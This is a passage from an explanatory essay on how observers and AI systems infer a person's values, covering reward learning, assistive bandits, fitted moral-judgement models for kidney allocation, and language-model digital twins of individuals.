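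In de Font-Reaulx's view, observers can infer values from other values in the same way that they infer them from actions. For example, Miriam values being vaccinated against flu as a way of avoiding flu, so an observer who records only that she values being vaccinated misses her reason. De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome as its value in itself plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about. To use invented numbers, if catching flu is worth −10 to Miriam, avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine would reduce her risk from 40 to 10 per cent, then her expected loss falls from 4 to 1. Being vaccinated is therefore worth 3 to her even if she gets nothing else from it. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

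De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have neglected these connections because they represent values with utility functions. Such a function can record that Miriam values both the vaccine and her health, but not that she values one because of the other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related argument that preferences leave out much of the meaning of people's values, and that utility functions do not allow for the fact that some values may not be measurable on a common scale.

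Observers could learn more about Ines from the connections between her values. If she values keeping her promises, she should also value whatever helps her keep them. She might write them in a diary, leave early in case the train is late, and avoid making promises she may have to break. A mere habit of turning up would not explain these precautions. If she spent her evenings looking for ways to get out of her commitments and help the strangers, habit would better explain why she turns up.

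But this method also assumes that Miriam is roughly rational. If an observer reverses the value of everything she cares about for its own sake, de Font-Reaulx's formula reverses the value of everything that follows from it. A Miriam who wanted flu would want to avoid the vaccine, so the reversed values fit together as well as the originals, and if she planned anti-rationally, she would still go to the clinic. The method also depends on finding the basic values first. It works well for scorpions because they threaten something that almost everyone wants. It is less useful for the woman on the footbridge, whose refusal to push the man does not seem to be a means to anything else.

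De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help a man smoke if he values smoking only because he wrongly believes it hardly affects his health. A description of the man's present values could include both his wish to smoke and the belief behind it.

### Candidates that agree where it matters

Observers may not need to find the true reward function. Several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data is unlimited, a problem called partial identifiability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which reward functions remain possible for several kinds of data, and considers which of the remaining differences would affect a given task. If the same action is best under all the candidates, the observer can act without choosing between them.

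This works for some of the uncertainty about Ines. Suppose a friend who manages her calendar has to book either a dinner Ines has promised to attend or an evening at a food bank. The dinner is the better choice under the first two rows of the table, so the friend doesn't need to know how noisily Ines chooses, but the food bank is better under the last two. If the friend only wanted to predict where Ines would go, all four rows would lead to the same prediction, and none of the uncertainty would matter.

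In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Ng had used a similar idea to teach machines to imitate experts. The machine may never recover the expert's reward function, but it does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standards. This has a drawback for someone who is unsure of her values, because an apprentice who imitated Ines would keep 73 per cent of her promises and copy the habit too. Skalse and Abate likewise note that inferring a person's true intentions is necessary for understanding her but not for imitating her.

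*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers an observer who watches two players, one of whom responds to the other. Seeing a player choose among three actions gives the observer only two comparisons, which are too few to determine how much weight the player puts on three features of the outcome. The paper therefore aims only for a reward function that predicts the player's best responses. It proves that observers who see just one fixed pair of strategies sometimes cannot find even such a function, however much data they collect.

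### People who are still finding out what they like

All these methods assume that the person already knows what she wants, even if she makes mistakes in pursuing it. But people often choose something to find out whether they like it. Katherine kept the baby clothes partly to try out the idea of having a second child. Anyone who assumed she already knew whether she wanted one would have taken this as a sign that she did.

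Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied how a robot can help someone who is still learning her own preferences. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, so the player has to divide her time between trying new machines and returning to good ones. In their version, the person says which machine she wants to play, and a robot decides which one to pull. Only she sees the payout, so the robot has to infer her preferences from her requests alone. Their everyday example is a robot that helps someone organise her desk while she experiments with different layouts.

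A robot that assumes a person already knows her own values can keep her from discovering them. Suppose she always asks for whatever has worked best so far, and the robot always gives her what she has asked for most often. If a better option happens to turn out badly the first time she tries it, she will go back to the familiar one. The robot will count this as evidence that she prefers the familiar option and keep choosing it, so she will never learn that the other is better.

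Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people who made 50 choices between four options. Each option gave either one point or nothing, and the simulated people did not know its fixed probability of giving a point. The table shows how many points they gained or lost on average by having a helper.

| How the simulated person learns | Helper knows how she learns | Helper assumes she already knows what she likes |
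|---|---|---|
| Usually asks for the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a win and switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Asks for each option in proportion to the chance that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the helper wrongly assumed that she already knew what she liked, she did worse than with no help in every case but one. The strategy in the second row, repeating after a win and switching after a loss, works poorly for someone on her own because she keeps abandoning good options after a little bad luck. But each request reveals whether she liked what she just got, so the right helper could bring her close to the best possible result. People who are bad at finding out what they like may therefore be easy to help if they react openly.

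Chan and colleagues also had observers estimate the payouts after watching only five choices, without helping. For three of the five strategies, observers who assumed that the person already knew the payouts made worse estimates than if they had not watched at all.

The experiments had no human participants, and the researchers do not know how real people learn their preferences. A helper with a wrong theory of learning could also do harm, and the simulated person in the first row benefited only if the helper had exactly the right theory. Slot machines are a worse model of moral values than of tastes. When Ines keeps a promise, she receives no payout that would show her whether she values keeping it. She may feel relief or regret, but she then has to interpret the feeling.

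A helper who decides what someone tries may also change what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss manipulative adverts. If people buy a product after seeing one, they may really want it, or the advert may have overridden their desires, and their behaviour fits both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an influence overrides someone's values when it puts her in situations where her behaviour serves those values badly. This definition seems right, but observers can apply it only if they already know what she values.

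In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how much an observer can infer about the preferences of someone who is still learning. In one of their models, the learner improves until, on average, she does almost as well as if she had always chosen the best option. The observer can then identify her favourite option by assuming it is the one she chose last. But they prove that no method can reliably recover how much she likes the others. If a woman tries many kinds of film and settles on thrillers, her choices may not reveal whether she liked comedies almost as much or hated them.

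In their other model, her estimates of what she likes become accurate, but she still chooses noisily. Her lapses are then informative, because she will choose comedies more often if she likes them nearly as much as thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the strength of her preferences from how often she chooses each option. They conjecture, but do not prove, that an observer could also learn at a particular rate to match her whole pattern of choices. The proof assumes that the observer already knows β, the reliability of her choices. If his figure for β were ten times too high, he would conclude that all her preferences were a tenth as strong as they are.

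## Estimating values from answers to test cases

An observer who infers values from everyday behaviour can't control which choices people face. If Ines makes promises mostly to close friends, and the strangers she could help mostly live far away, her conduct won't show whether she cares about promises, friendship or distance. A researcher who asks her about invented cases can vary these factors one at a time.

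To estimate a person's values from her answers to test cases, researchers choose the features that may matter, build pairs of cases in which those features vary, and record which case she chooses in each pair. They then fit a weight to each feature, check whether the weights predict her answers to new cases, and show her the result. Someone who is unsure of her own values benefits most from the last two steps, which give her a description she can test and dispute.

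### A worked example

Suppose the woman on the footbridge wants to know how she weighs saving lives against causing a death. Over several weeks she judges many cases in which she can save some people only by doing something that kills one other person. She says she would act in 27 per cent of the cases with two people to save, 50 per cent of those with four, and 73 per cent of those with six.

In the noisy-choice formula, with β set to 1, these percentages correspond to totals of −1, 0 and 1. The total rises by 1 for every two extra people, so each life saved counts 0.5. At four people the total is zero, so causing the death must count −2 to cancel out 4 × 0.5. These weights also predict her answers to cases she has not judged, such as one with eight people to save.

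| People saved | Total | Chance that she acts | Best guess is right | Two of her answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 61% |
| 8 (new case) | 2 | 88% | 88% | 79% |

The researcher can now tell her that she treats causing one death as about as bad as failing to save four people. She would have to answer many questions to get a reliable figure. If she judged the six-person case only 20 times, the share of times she acted would typically differ by chance from 73 per cent by about 10 points.

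### The ceiling on accuracy

In the six-person case, she chooses to act 73 per cent of the time, so the best prediction is always that she will act. Even a model with exactly the right weights would be wrong 27 per cent of the time. Her own previous answer is a worse predictor. Two independent answers agree if she acts both times or refuses both times, and the probability of that is 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61 per cent. A good model can therefore predict her next answer better than her last answer does, because the model averages out the noise in single answers.

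Predictions can be poor because the model is bad or because the person's answers vary. Researchers can tell which by repeating some of the cases. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave 404 people 60 comparisons between invented kidney patients in each of three to five sessions, and repeated six of the comparisons throughout. Depending on the comparison, 6 to 20 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual one. If someone departs from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time, no model can predict her answer to that case correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, and two of her answers will agree only 68 per cent of the time.

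Models fitted to individual participants had the highest error rates for people whose answers and fitted models both varied a lot. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for these people than for those who were steady in both respects.

### Who should get the kidney

Much of this research grew out of a study of kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Sometimes several sets of swaps would help the same number of patients, so the exchange needs a tie-breaker. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to base the tie-breaker on ordinary people's moral judgements.

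Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people to name four attributes of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to. Eighty answers favoured considering age, 53 favoured aspects of health that people can control, such as diet and drug use, and 44 favoured general health. Only 18 favoured considering whether the patient had dependents. They kept the top three, but acknowledge that they had used age as an example in the instructions, which probably made it more popular.

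They then gave each attribute two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had consumed one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values combine into eight profiles, which form 28 pairs. Another 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, making 8,092 choices.

The researchers fitted a score to each profile using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people choose patient i over patient j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). This is the noisy-choice formula in a different notation, with each score equal to the exponential of a value. They gave the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank a score of 1. Changing one attribute of this patient lowered the score to 0.24 for skin cancer in remission, 0.10 for heavy drinking, and 0.07 for being 70. The model therefore predicts that people will choose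 the original patient over the one with skin cancer in remission about 81 per cent of the time, and over the 70-year-old about 93 per cent.

In simulated exchanges, the scores had a large effect. Patients with the most popular profile got a match almost twice as often as those with the least popular one. But when Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the matches hardly changed. Breaking ties required only a ranking, so errors in the exact scores would have done little harm.

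These scores describe the respondents as a group. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) notes that Freedman and colleagues estimated a single set of scores from everyone's pooled choices. If half the respondents had considered only age and the other half only drinking, the pooled scores would have suggested that people balance the two, even though no respondent did. A person who wants to know her own values needs a model fitted to her own answers.

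### Two descriptions that predict equally well

Later studies have fitted such individual models. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which patient should receive a kidney. They analysed data from 19 people in one study and 52 in another, and their models predicted about 90 per cent of each person's answers.

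People agree about many of these cases. When Boerstler and colleagues compared models fitted to two different people, the models made the same prediction for nearly 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients. Much of any model's accuracy therefore comes from judgements that most people share, and a person learns little from it about herself in particular.

High accuracy also doesn't show that a model has the right form. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, used the same data to compare weighted sums with models based on rules. In their approach, the person first converts each feature into a contribution, then adds up the contributions and compares the totals:

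P(A) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)]), where σ turns the difference into a probability, as in the noisy-choice formula.

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the values of feature i for the two patients, and hᵢ is the rule the person applies to that feature. In a weighted sum, hᵢ multiplies the feature's value by a weight, so three children count three times as much as one. Another person might count having any children as 1 and having none as 0. The rule for one feature can also depend on another feature.

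| Average accuracy | Real people, first study | Real people, second study | Simulated rule-followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic model) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Rule-based model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The rule-based model was clearly better for simulated people whom the researchers had programmed to use rules, but hardly better for real people. Perhaps few of the real participants followed rules. It is also possible that many did and that accuracy was too blunt a measure to show it. Participants in these studies gave their usual answer to repeated cases 96 and 93 per cent of the time on average. If the other cases were similar, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time has little room for improvement, whatever form it takes. (The ceiling is uncertain, because the researchers had designed half of the repeated cases to be easy.)

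Both models implied that one participant cared most about patients' dependents and drinking. In the rule-based model, though, having one dependent instead of none made a much bigger difference than having two instead of one, and the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The weighted sum contained neither rule. The two models predicted 78 and 76 per cent of this person's answers, a smaller difference than came from just splitting the data in different ways. The predictions would therefore have given the participant almost no basis for choosing between two quite different accounts of their own values.

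Fitting a model of the wrong form can also make people look less consistent than they are. Boerstler and colleagues simulated someone who always follows the same rule, favouring the patient who has waited longer, considering elderly dependents only if the waiting times are equal, and so on down a fixed list. Weighted sums fitted to this person's answers from different sessions still made the same prediction for only about 90 per cent of possible pairs. Random forests, a more flexible method that can represent such rules, did no better, so the inconsistency was partly due to having only 60 questions per session.

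A strict prohibition is especially easy to mistake for a weight. Suppose the woman on the footbridge would never push anyone, however many people it would save, and the researcher asks only about cases with up to 20 people. A weight of −15 for pushing fits her refusals almost perfectly, since the total for 20 people is 10 − 15 = −5, and the chance that she acts is below 1 per cent. But the total for 40 people is +5, so the model predicts that she would almost certainly push. The researcher would find the mistake only by asking about cases more extreme than those used to fit the model.

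### Features that the researcher left out

A weighted sum includes only the features that someone thought to include, so its predictions can be wrong if an important one is missing. Suppose the woman counts each life saved as 0.5, causing a death as −1, and a further −2 if the death is the means of saving the others. With six people to save, she acts 88 per cent of the time if the death is a side effect and 50 per cent of the time if it is a means. A researcher who mixes equal numbers of these cases without recording the difference will see her act 69 per cent of the time, and conclude that causing a death counts about −2.2. The model will then predict 69 per cent for every six-person case, which is too low when the death is a side effect and too high when it is a means. Asking more questions would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct these predictions.

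Such a mistake makes the model err in the same direction in cases that share the missing feature. One way to find these errors is to compare the weighted sum with a model flexible enough to pick up almost any pattern, and examine the cases where the flexible model predicts better. This requires a lot of data. The Moral Machine, an online survey, collected judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare when it has to harm either passengers or pedestrians. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), used these judgements to find features that earlier modellers had omitted. But a method that relies on many people's answers will mainly find features that matter to many people. If one person has an unusual concern, a few hundred of her own answers may not reveal it.

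Researchers can also ask people what a model is missing. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about which patient should get a kidney and why. Two said that a patient's children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. A model that records only the number of dependents cannot represent this concern, however many questions people answer.

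The interviews also support the suspicion that weighted sums have the wrong form. Ten of the 20 participants applied thresholds or otherwise transformed the features. One of them did not distinguish between one dependent and two, because a child's suffering at losing a parent would be enormous in either case. Another cared more about waiting time when the patients were similar in other respects, whereas a weighted sum gives waiting time the same weight whatever the patients' other features are.

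Even so, when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that assigning weights to features best matched their own. They could say which features weighed more, but not by how much. Their reasons in particular cases revealed more about how they decided than these general descriptions did. Six participants were unsure of some of their judgements, and four changed their minds during the interview. One of the four first said that working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later counted them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. This participant may already have had that concern, or the interview may have created it.

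### From features to named values

People care about years on a waiting list because of underlying values, such as fairness or need. Research on "value-system learning" tries to estimate these values. It treats a person's overall judgement of an option as a weighted sum of how well the option fits each of several named values.

Suppose that giving a kidney to Ann scores 0.8 for benefit and 0.2 for fairness, and giving it to Bill scores 0.4 and 0.9. Someone who weights benefit at 0.7 and fairness at 0.3 gives Ann a total of 0.62 and Bill 0.55, so she favours Ann. With equal weights, the totals are 0.50 and 0.65, and she favours Bill. To explain a person's choices this way, a researcher has to learn both the person's weights and how each option scores on each value.

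*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) proposes methods for learning both from demonstrations and comparisons. It tests them on two simulated problems, one about firefighting and one about choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the road problem, the values were correlated, which made the weights harder to learn. An observer has the same difficulty with Ines, whose promises mostly involve friends.

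*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to groups. Each person reports which of two courses of action she prefers overall and which accords better with each value. A program then sorts people into clusters and gives each cluster its own weights. A good solution reproduces the members' preferences without clusters that are nearly the same. The researchers tested this method in artificial environments too, so it is not yet known how well it would describe real people.

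Their method assumes that people nearly agree about what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. Their example of a field with such agreement is medicine. The kidney interviews give reason to doubt that it exists, at least among the public. Some participants thought it fair to favour whoever had waited longest. Others worried about being unfair to patients without children, or to patients whose obesity was due to poverty or genes. Two people could both put a weight of 0.5 on fairness and favour different patients every time. A program built on the assumption that they meant the same thing by the word would use different weights to try to account for their disagreement.

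### Asking for reasons

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, has developed a method that starts from people's reasons instead of their choices. A chatbot interviews someone about what she would pay attention to in a difficult situation, and why. It then drafts a short statement of the value behind her answers, which she can correct. For example, someone who says she would be honest with a sick friend might end up with a statement about noticing what the friend is ready to hear. Nobody would have listed that as a feature in advance.

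This helps with missing features, and a person can recognise or reject a sentence more easily than a set of weights. But the sentence may be wrong about what produces her judgements. An interviewer who relied on the explanations that Cushman and colleagues collected would usually have missed the distinction between means and side effects, which a researcher would have found at once by varying it across the test cases.

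Interviews and test cases work better together. An interview can suggest features and rules that a researcher would not have thought of, and test cases can show whether those features and rules predict the person's judgements. If she says that children matter only when they are young, the researcher can vary the children's ages and see whether her answers change. It is best to do this some time after the interview, since she may otherwise try to make her answers consistent with what she has just said.

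### Imagined choices and real ones

All the kidney judgements were hypothetical, and people may act differently when the harm is real. Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets tested this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). They told participants that five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but participants did not know that. People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to leave the button alone as people who faced it. Participants' answers to standard moral dilemmas also did not predict what they did.

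We should expect some of this lack of prediction because choices are noisy. Each participant faced the mice only once, and even a perfect model of the woman in the worked example would often be wrong about a single decision. But noise doesn't explain why people pressed the button more often when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. Some of the difference may arise because a short description conveys so little. *What We Say and What We Do* (FeldmanHall et al., 2012) found that giving people more information about the situation moved their hypothetical choices closer to real behaviour.

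This matters most if values are dispositions to choose. If they are judgements about what is good, a person's hypothetical answers may describe her values accurately even if she would act differently. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants which patient should receive the kidney, not which one they would give it to, so the resulting models are better evidence of participants' judgements than of how they would act.

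### Reading one's own weights

The woman in the worked example could dismiss a single refusal as a lapse, but a weight of −2 for causing a death is harder to dismiss because it summarises hundreds of answers. It shows that her judgements regularly depend on something her utilitarianism ignores. It also implies an exchange rate of four lives to one, which she would have struggled to find by introspection.

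But the −2 may reflect a general reluctance to interfere as well as, or instead of, the weight she gives to a death. Acting killed someone in all her cases, so either would have produced the same answers. The researcher can separate the two by asking her about cases in which acting harms nobody. If she still hesitates, part of the −2 is reluctance to interfere. Further cases could separate the effect of killing from that of touching the victim or using a death as a means. Even then, her answers would not show whether the rest of the −2 reflects a value or an unwanted aversion.

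The researcher could ask her whether the model describes her, but her agreement would not prove that it does. Cousins and colleagues leave it to future studies to test how well people understand and trust the models fitted to them. Such a study could show each participant two models, one fitted to her own answers and one to a stranger's, and ask which is hers. Since two people's models agree about most cases, the researchers would need to show her the cases where they differ. If participants did no better than chance, a person's feeling that a model describes her would be very weak evidence that it does.

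## Reproducing a person's moral judgements with a trained model

A researcher who fits weights to a person's answers has to choose the features first, and may leave out one that matters to that person. A language model doesn't need a list of features. If it has enough information about a person, it can take a case described in ordinary words and produce the answer she would probably give. Building such a model is reproduction, Sotala's second way of resolving descriptive uncertainty. Researchers call the model a digital twin, a term from engineering, where it means a computer model kept up to date with sensor readings from a physical system such as a turbine.

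### Fitting a model to one person

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. To make it answer like a particular person, a researcher can put information about her, such as an interview transcript or her answers to past questions, in the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers. If she has written too much to fit in a prompt, a search program can pick out the relevant passages for each question. The researcher can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on her emails, essays or messages until its predictions shift towards what she would write. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) explain in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* that fine-tuning teaches the model her tone and preferences, while the search lets it draw on facts about her.

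Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected the *Twin-2K-500* data for building digital twins through prompts. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, over four sessions that took almost two and a half hours in total. The researchers held back the answers to 88 questions, mostly from classic experiments on judgement and choice, and had a model predict them from each person's other answers.

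They scored a yes-or-no answer as 1 if the model matched the person and 0 if it didn't. For an answer on a scale, they divided the distance between the two answers by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model chose 6, the score was 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged about 72 per cent. When the participants answered the same questions again a few weeks later, they scored 82 per cent against their earlier answers. The twins' relative accuracy, which is the first figure divided by the second, was 88 per cent.

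Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported a similar result in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed each participant for two hours and gave the transcripts to a model. The model's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, matched participants' answers 85 per cent as well as participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. When the model had only demographic information, the figure was about 71 per cent.

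### A moral adviser and a silent patient

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, describe a hypothetical model of this kind, called iSAGE, that would help people discover their own values. They object that earlier designs for artificial moral advisers treat values as fixed, whether the developer supplies them or the user states them at the start. They think people's values shift with experience, often without people noticing.

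A user would choose what to train iSAGE on, such as her reflections on ethical topics, social media posts and questionnaire answers. When she asked for advice, the response would describe which values someone with her history of choices seems to put first, and what such a person would probably do now. It would also include a confidence level and the weight given to each factor. She could reject the description, but she would then have to consider why it didn't fit.

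In one of their examples, Alex cares deeply about her family, but a new job keeps her travelling. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting home less often. It alerts her to this and adds that, over the past year, family and loyalty have become less dominant among her values than career and success.

The first observation would be useful, but the second goes beyond the evidence. Alex's calendar would look the same if she valued her family as much as ever but couldn't get away, or if she expected the travelling to end in spring. Observers had the same problem with Ines and her promises, and giving a language model more data of the same kind doesn't solve it. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is theoretical and that nobody has tested whether such models can give people self-knowledge or moral guidance.

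In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a different use, which is to infer what treatments a patient would accept when she can't make decisions. They suggest fitting a language model to the patient's own writing and other records. Earlier proposals for a patient preference predictor relied on statistics about what similar people want. Doctors usually ask the patient's relatives what she would have wanted, but a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that such surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly only about 68 per cent of the time.

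Unlike Alex, who can argue with iSAGE, the patient can't correct her model. Doctors would therefore need good evidence beforehand that such models capture what individual patients want, not just what most patients want.

### The majority baseline

Suppose the woman on the footbridge judges 100 cases, and in 80 of them she gives the same answer as most people. A program that knows nothing about her could score 80 per cent by always giving the majority answer. If a model fitted to her scores 85 per cent, it has closed a quarter of the gap between the majority answer and perfect prediction:

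(85 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.25.

The model has therefore captured a quarter of what is individual about her judgements. If her answers vary so much from day to day that no model could exceed 95 per cent accuracy, the share rises to 5/15, or a third. Either way, describing the model as 85 per cent accurate greatly overstates how much it has captured about her in particular.

The baseline can be very high for moral judgements. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a 2023 study that compared ratings by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, with human ratings of 464 moral scenarios, from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. The correlation was 0.95. But the human ratings were averages, and a model could match them perfectly without predicting how any individual differs from them. The same caution applies to Delphi, a model trained on about 1.75 million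 moral judgements. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), most of these came from educated American crowd workers, so Delphi's answers indicate what such people tend to think.

The kidney models of Boerstler and colleagues were 90 per cent accurate, but always predicting the majority's choice would probably also have been more than 80 per cent accurate. Models of two different people agreed about nearly 80 per cent of pairs, and a person usually agrees with the majority more often than with one other individual. The models may therefore have captured less than half of what distinguished each person's judgements from the majority's.

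### Twins on new questions

Toubia and colleagues did not compare their twins with twins given only demographic information, so a good deal of their 88 per cent could have been achieved without knowing anything more about each person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited Toubia's participants back for 19 preregistered studies, with 164 outcomes on topics such as privacy, politics, fairness and hiring by algorithm, and put the same questions to the participants' twins. Altogether 1,784 people took part.

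| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question, but nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The personal information closed only about 5 per cent of the gap between the generic model's accuracy and perfect accuracy. If the highest achievable accuracy were 82 per cent, the retest figure for the earlier questions, the information would still have closed only about 17 per cent of that smaller gap. Most of the improvement came from the demographic facts, and adding hundreds of other answers made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

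These figures also show why relative accuracy can mislead. If people's retest accuracy on the new questions were also 82 per cent, the relative accuracy would be 77 per cent for random answers and 90 per cent for the generic model.

The correlations are more encouraging. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A model given all their answers might predict 3 and 5, which is no closer on average but puts them in the right order. The twins could therefore rank people to some extent, though a correlation of 0.2 is weak. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person, as Morris and colleagues did, which tends to give higher values.

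Part of the difficulty was that the personal data revealed rather little about the new questions. Peng and colleagues gave the same data to a conventional statistical program and trained it on up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given nobody's answers to the new questions, did about as well on this measure as the program did when trained on 180 people's answers. The models therefore made reasonable use of the data they had.

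Choosing more relevant data can help. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found that when twins predicted answers to a personality test, a selection of closely related facts about the person worked nearly as well as all the available data. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), twins given a person's earlier ratings of health messages predicted her ratings of other messages better than generic language models or conventional programs did. This suggests that a twin of the woman on the footbridge should be given her verdicts on other moral cases, and that her answers about shopping or memory would add little.

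Changing the underlying model has helped less. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off gave the best overall correlation, 0.23. Zhang and Ma repeated the Twin-2K-500 test with other models, some of them from 2026, and found accuracies between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent. The correlations for individual questions were mostly below 0.3, and were no better than chance for about half the tasks. AI companies have since released stronger models, but greater general ability doesn't give a model the facts it is missing about a person.

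### What the tests suggest about moral judgements

None of these large studies treated moral judgement as a separate domain, but some of their results bear on it. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers correlated more strongly with those of their human counterparts on questions about conflict and helping others than on politics or questions where one answer looks more respectable. The twins leaned towards the respectable answer. For example, they were more likely than their counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and that they were willing to pay taxes to improve everyone's healthcare.

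The twins' answers also varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the generic model's answers than to those of the people they were meant to imitate. A twin with these tendencies would be least reliable where a person's values are unusual or embarrassing, which is also where she is likely to need help describing them. This unreliability would be a particular problem for the patient preference predictor, because the twins were less accurate for people with little education or low incomes, and for people whose political views or religious habits were not moderate.

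Zhang and Ma report a more specific failure on a classic question about a vaccine that prevents a deadly flu but carries a smaller risk of killing the person who takes it. About 45 per cent of people typically refuse the vaccine, apparently because they would rather risk death by doing nothing than by doing something. For the five models with reported figures, between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of twins refused it. The question involves the distinction between acting and not acting that affected people's verdicts in the trolley studies, though it is not quite a moral dilemma because the risk is to oneself. A twin that nearly always takes the vaccine may also underestimate how much that distinction matters to a particular person.

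A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask people to judge 200 varied moral cases and give a model each person's answers to half of them. They would then compare the model's predictions for the other half with the majority answer, the predictions of an identical model given only the person's demographics, and those of a weighted sum fitted to the same answers. The most informative cases would be those where a person disagrees with the majority and gives the same answer when asked again.

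### From agreement to possession

Suppose a twin passed such a test. Someone might then argue that it has the woman's values.

1. The twin gives the same answers as the woman to the cases that researchers tested.
2. If so, it would give the same answers as she would to untested cases.
3. A system that would match all her answers has her values.
4. So the twin has her values.

The results so far don't support the first premise for moral judgements, and other kinds of resemblance are a poor substitute. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) reports that models with access to politicians' past tweets could write new ones that were largely indistinguishable from the politicians' own. But a politician's staffer can also do that without sharing the politician's views.

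A fine-tuned model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett is a harder case, because its answers had content as well as style. In the original study, by Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, readers saw Dennett's answer alongside four by the model and had to pick his. Experts on his work succeeded about half the time, far more often than the one in five expected from guessing. This result partly supports both Annoni and colleagues, who say that readers could largely tell the model's answers from Dennett's, and Lang (2025), who says in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that they could not reliably do so.

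The second premise fails if the model does well on the tested cases for reasons that won't carry over, for example because its training data included discussions of them. Peng and colleagues found that twins strongly preferred default options in a famous experiment, as people do, but not in a new experiment on the same tendency. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) warns that researchers can't determine whether commercial models were trained on the classic tasks in Twin-2K-500. Since trolley cases are among the most discussed examples in philosophy, a twin's success with them would be weak evidence about how it would do on anything else.

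The twin may also have no single answer to a given case. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models' moral judgements change with the language of the prompt and with cues about persona or framing. People's judgements change with wording too, so a good twin should reproduce some of this variation. But its answers should change when the woman's would, which researchers could check by giving both the same reworded cases.

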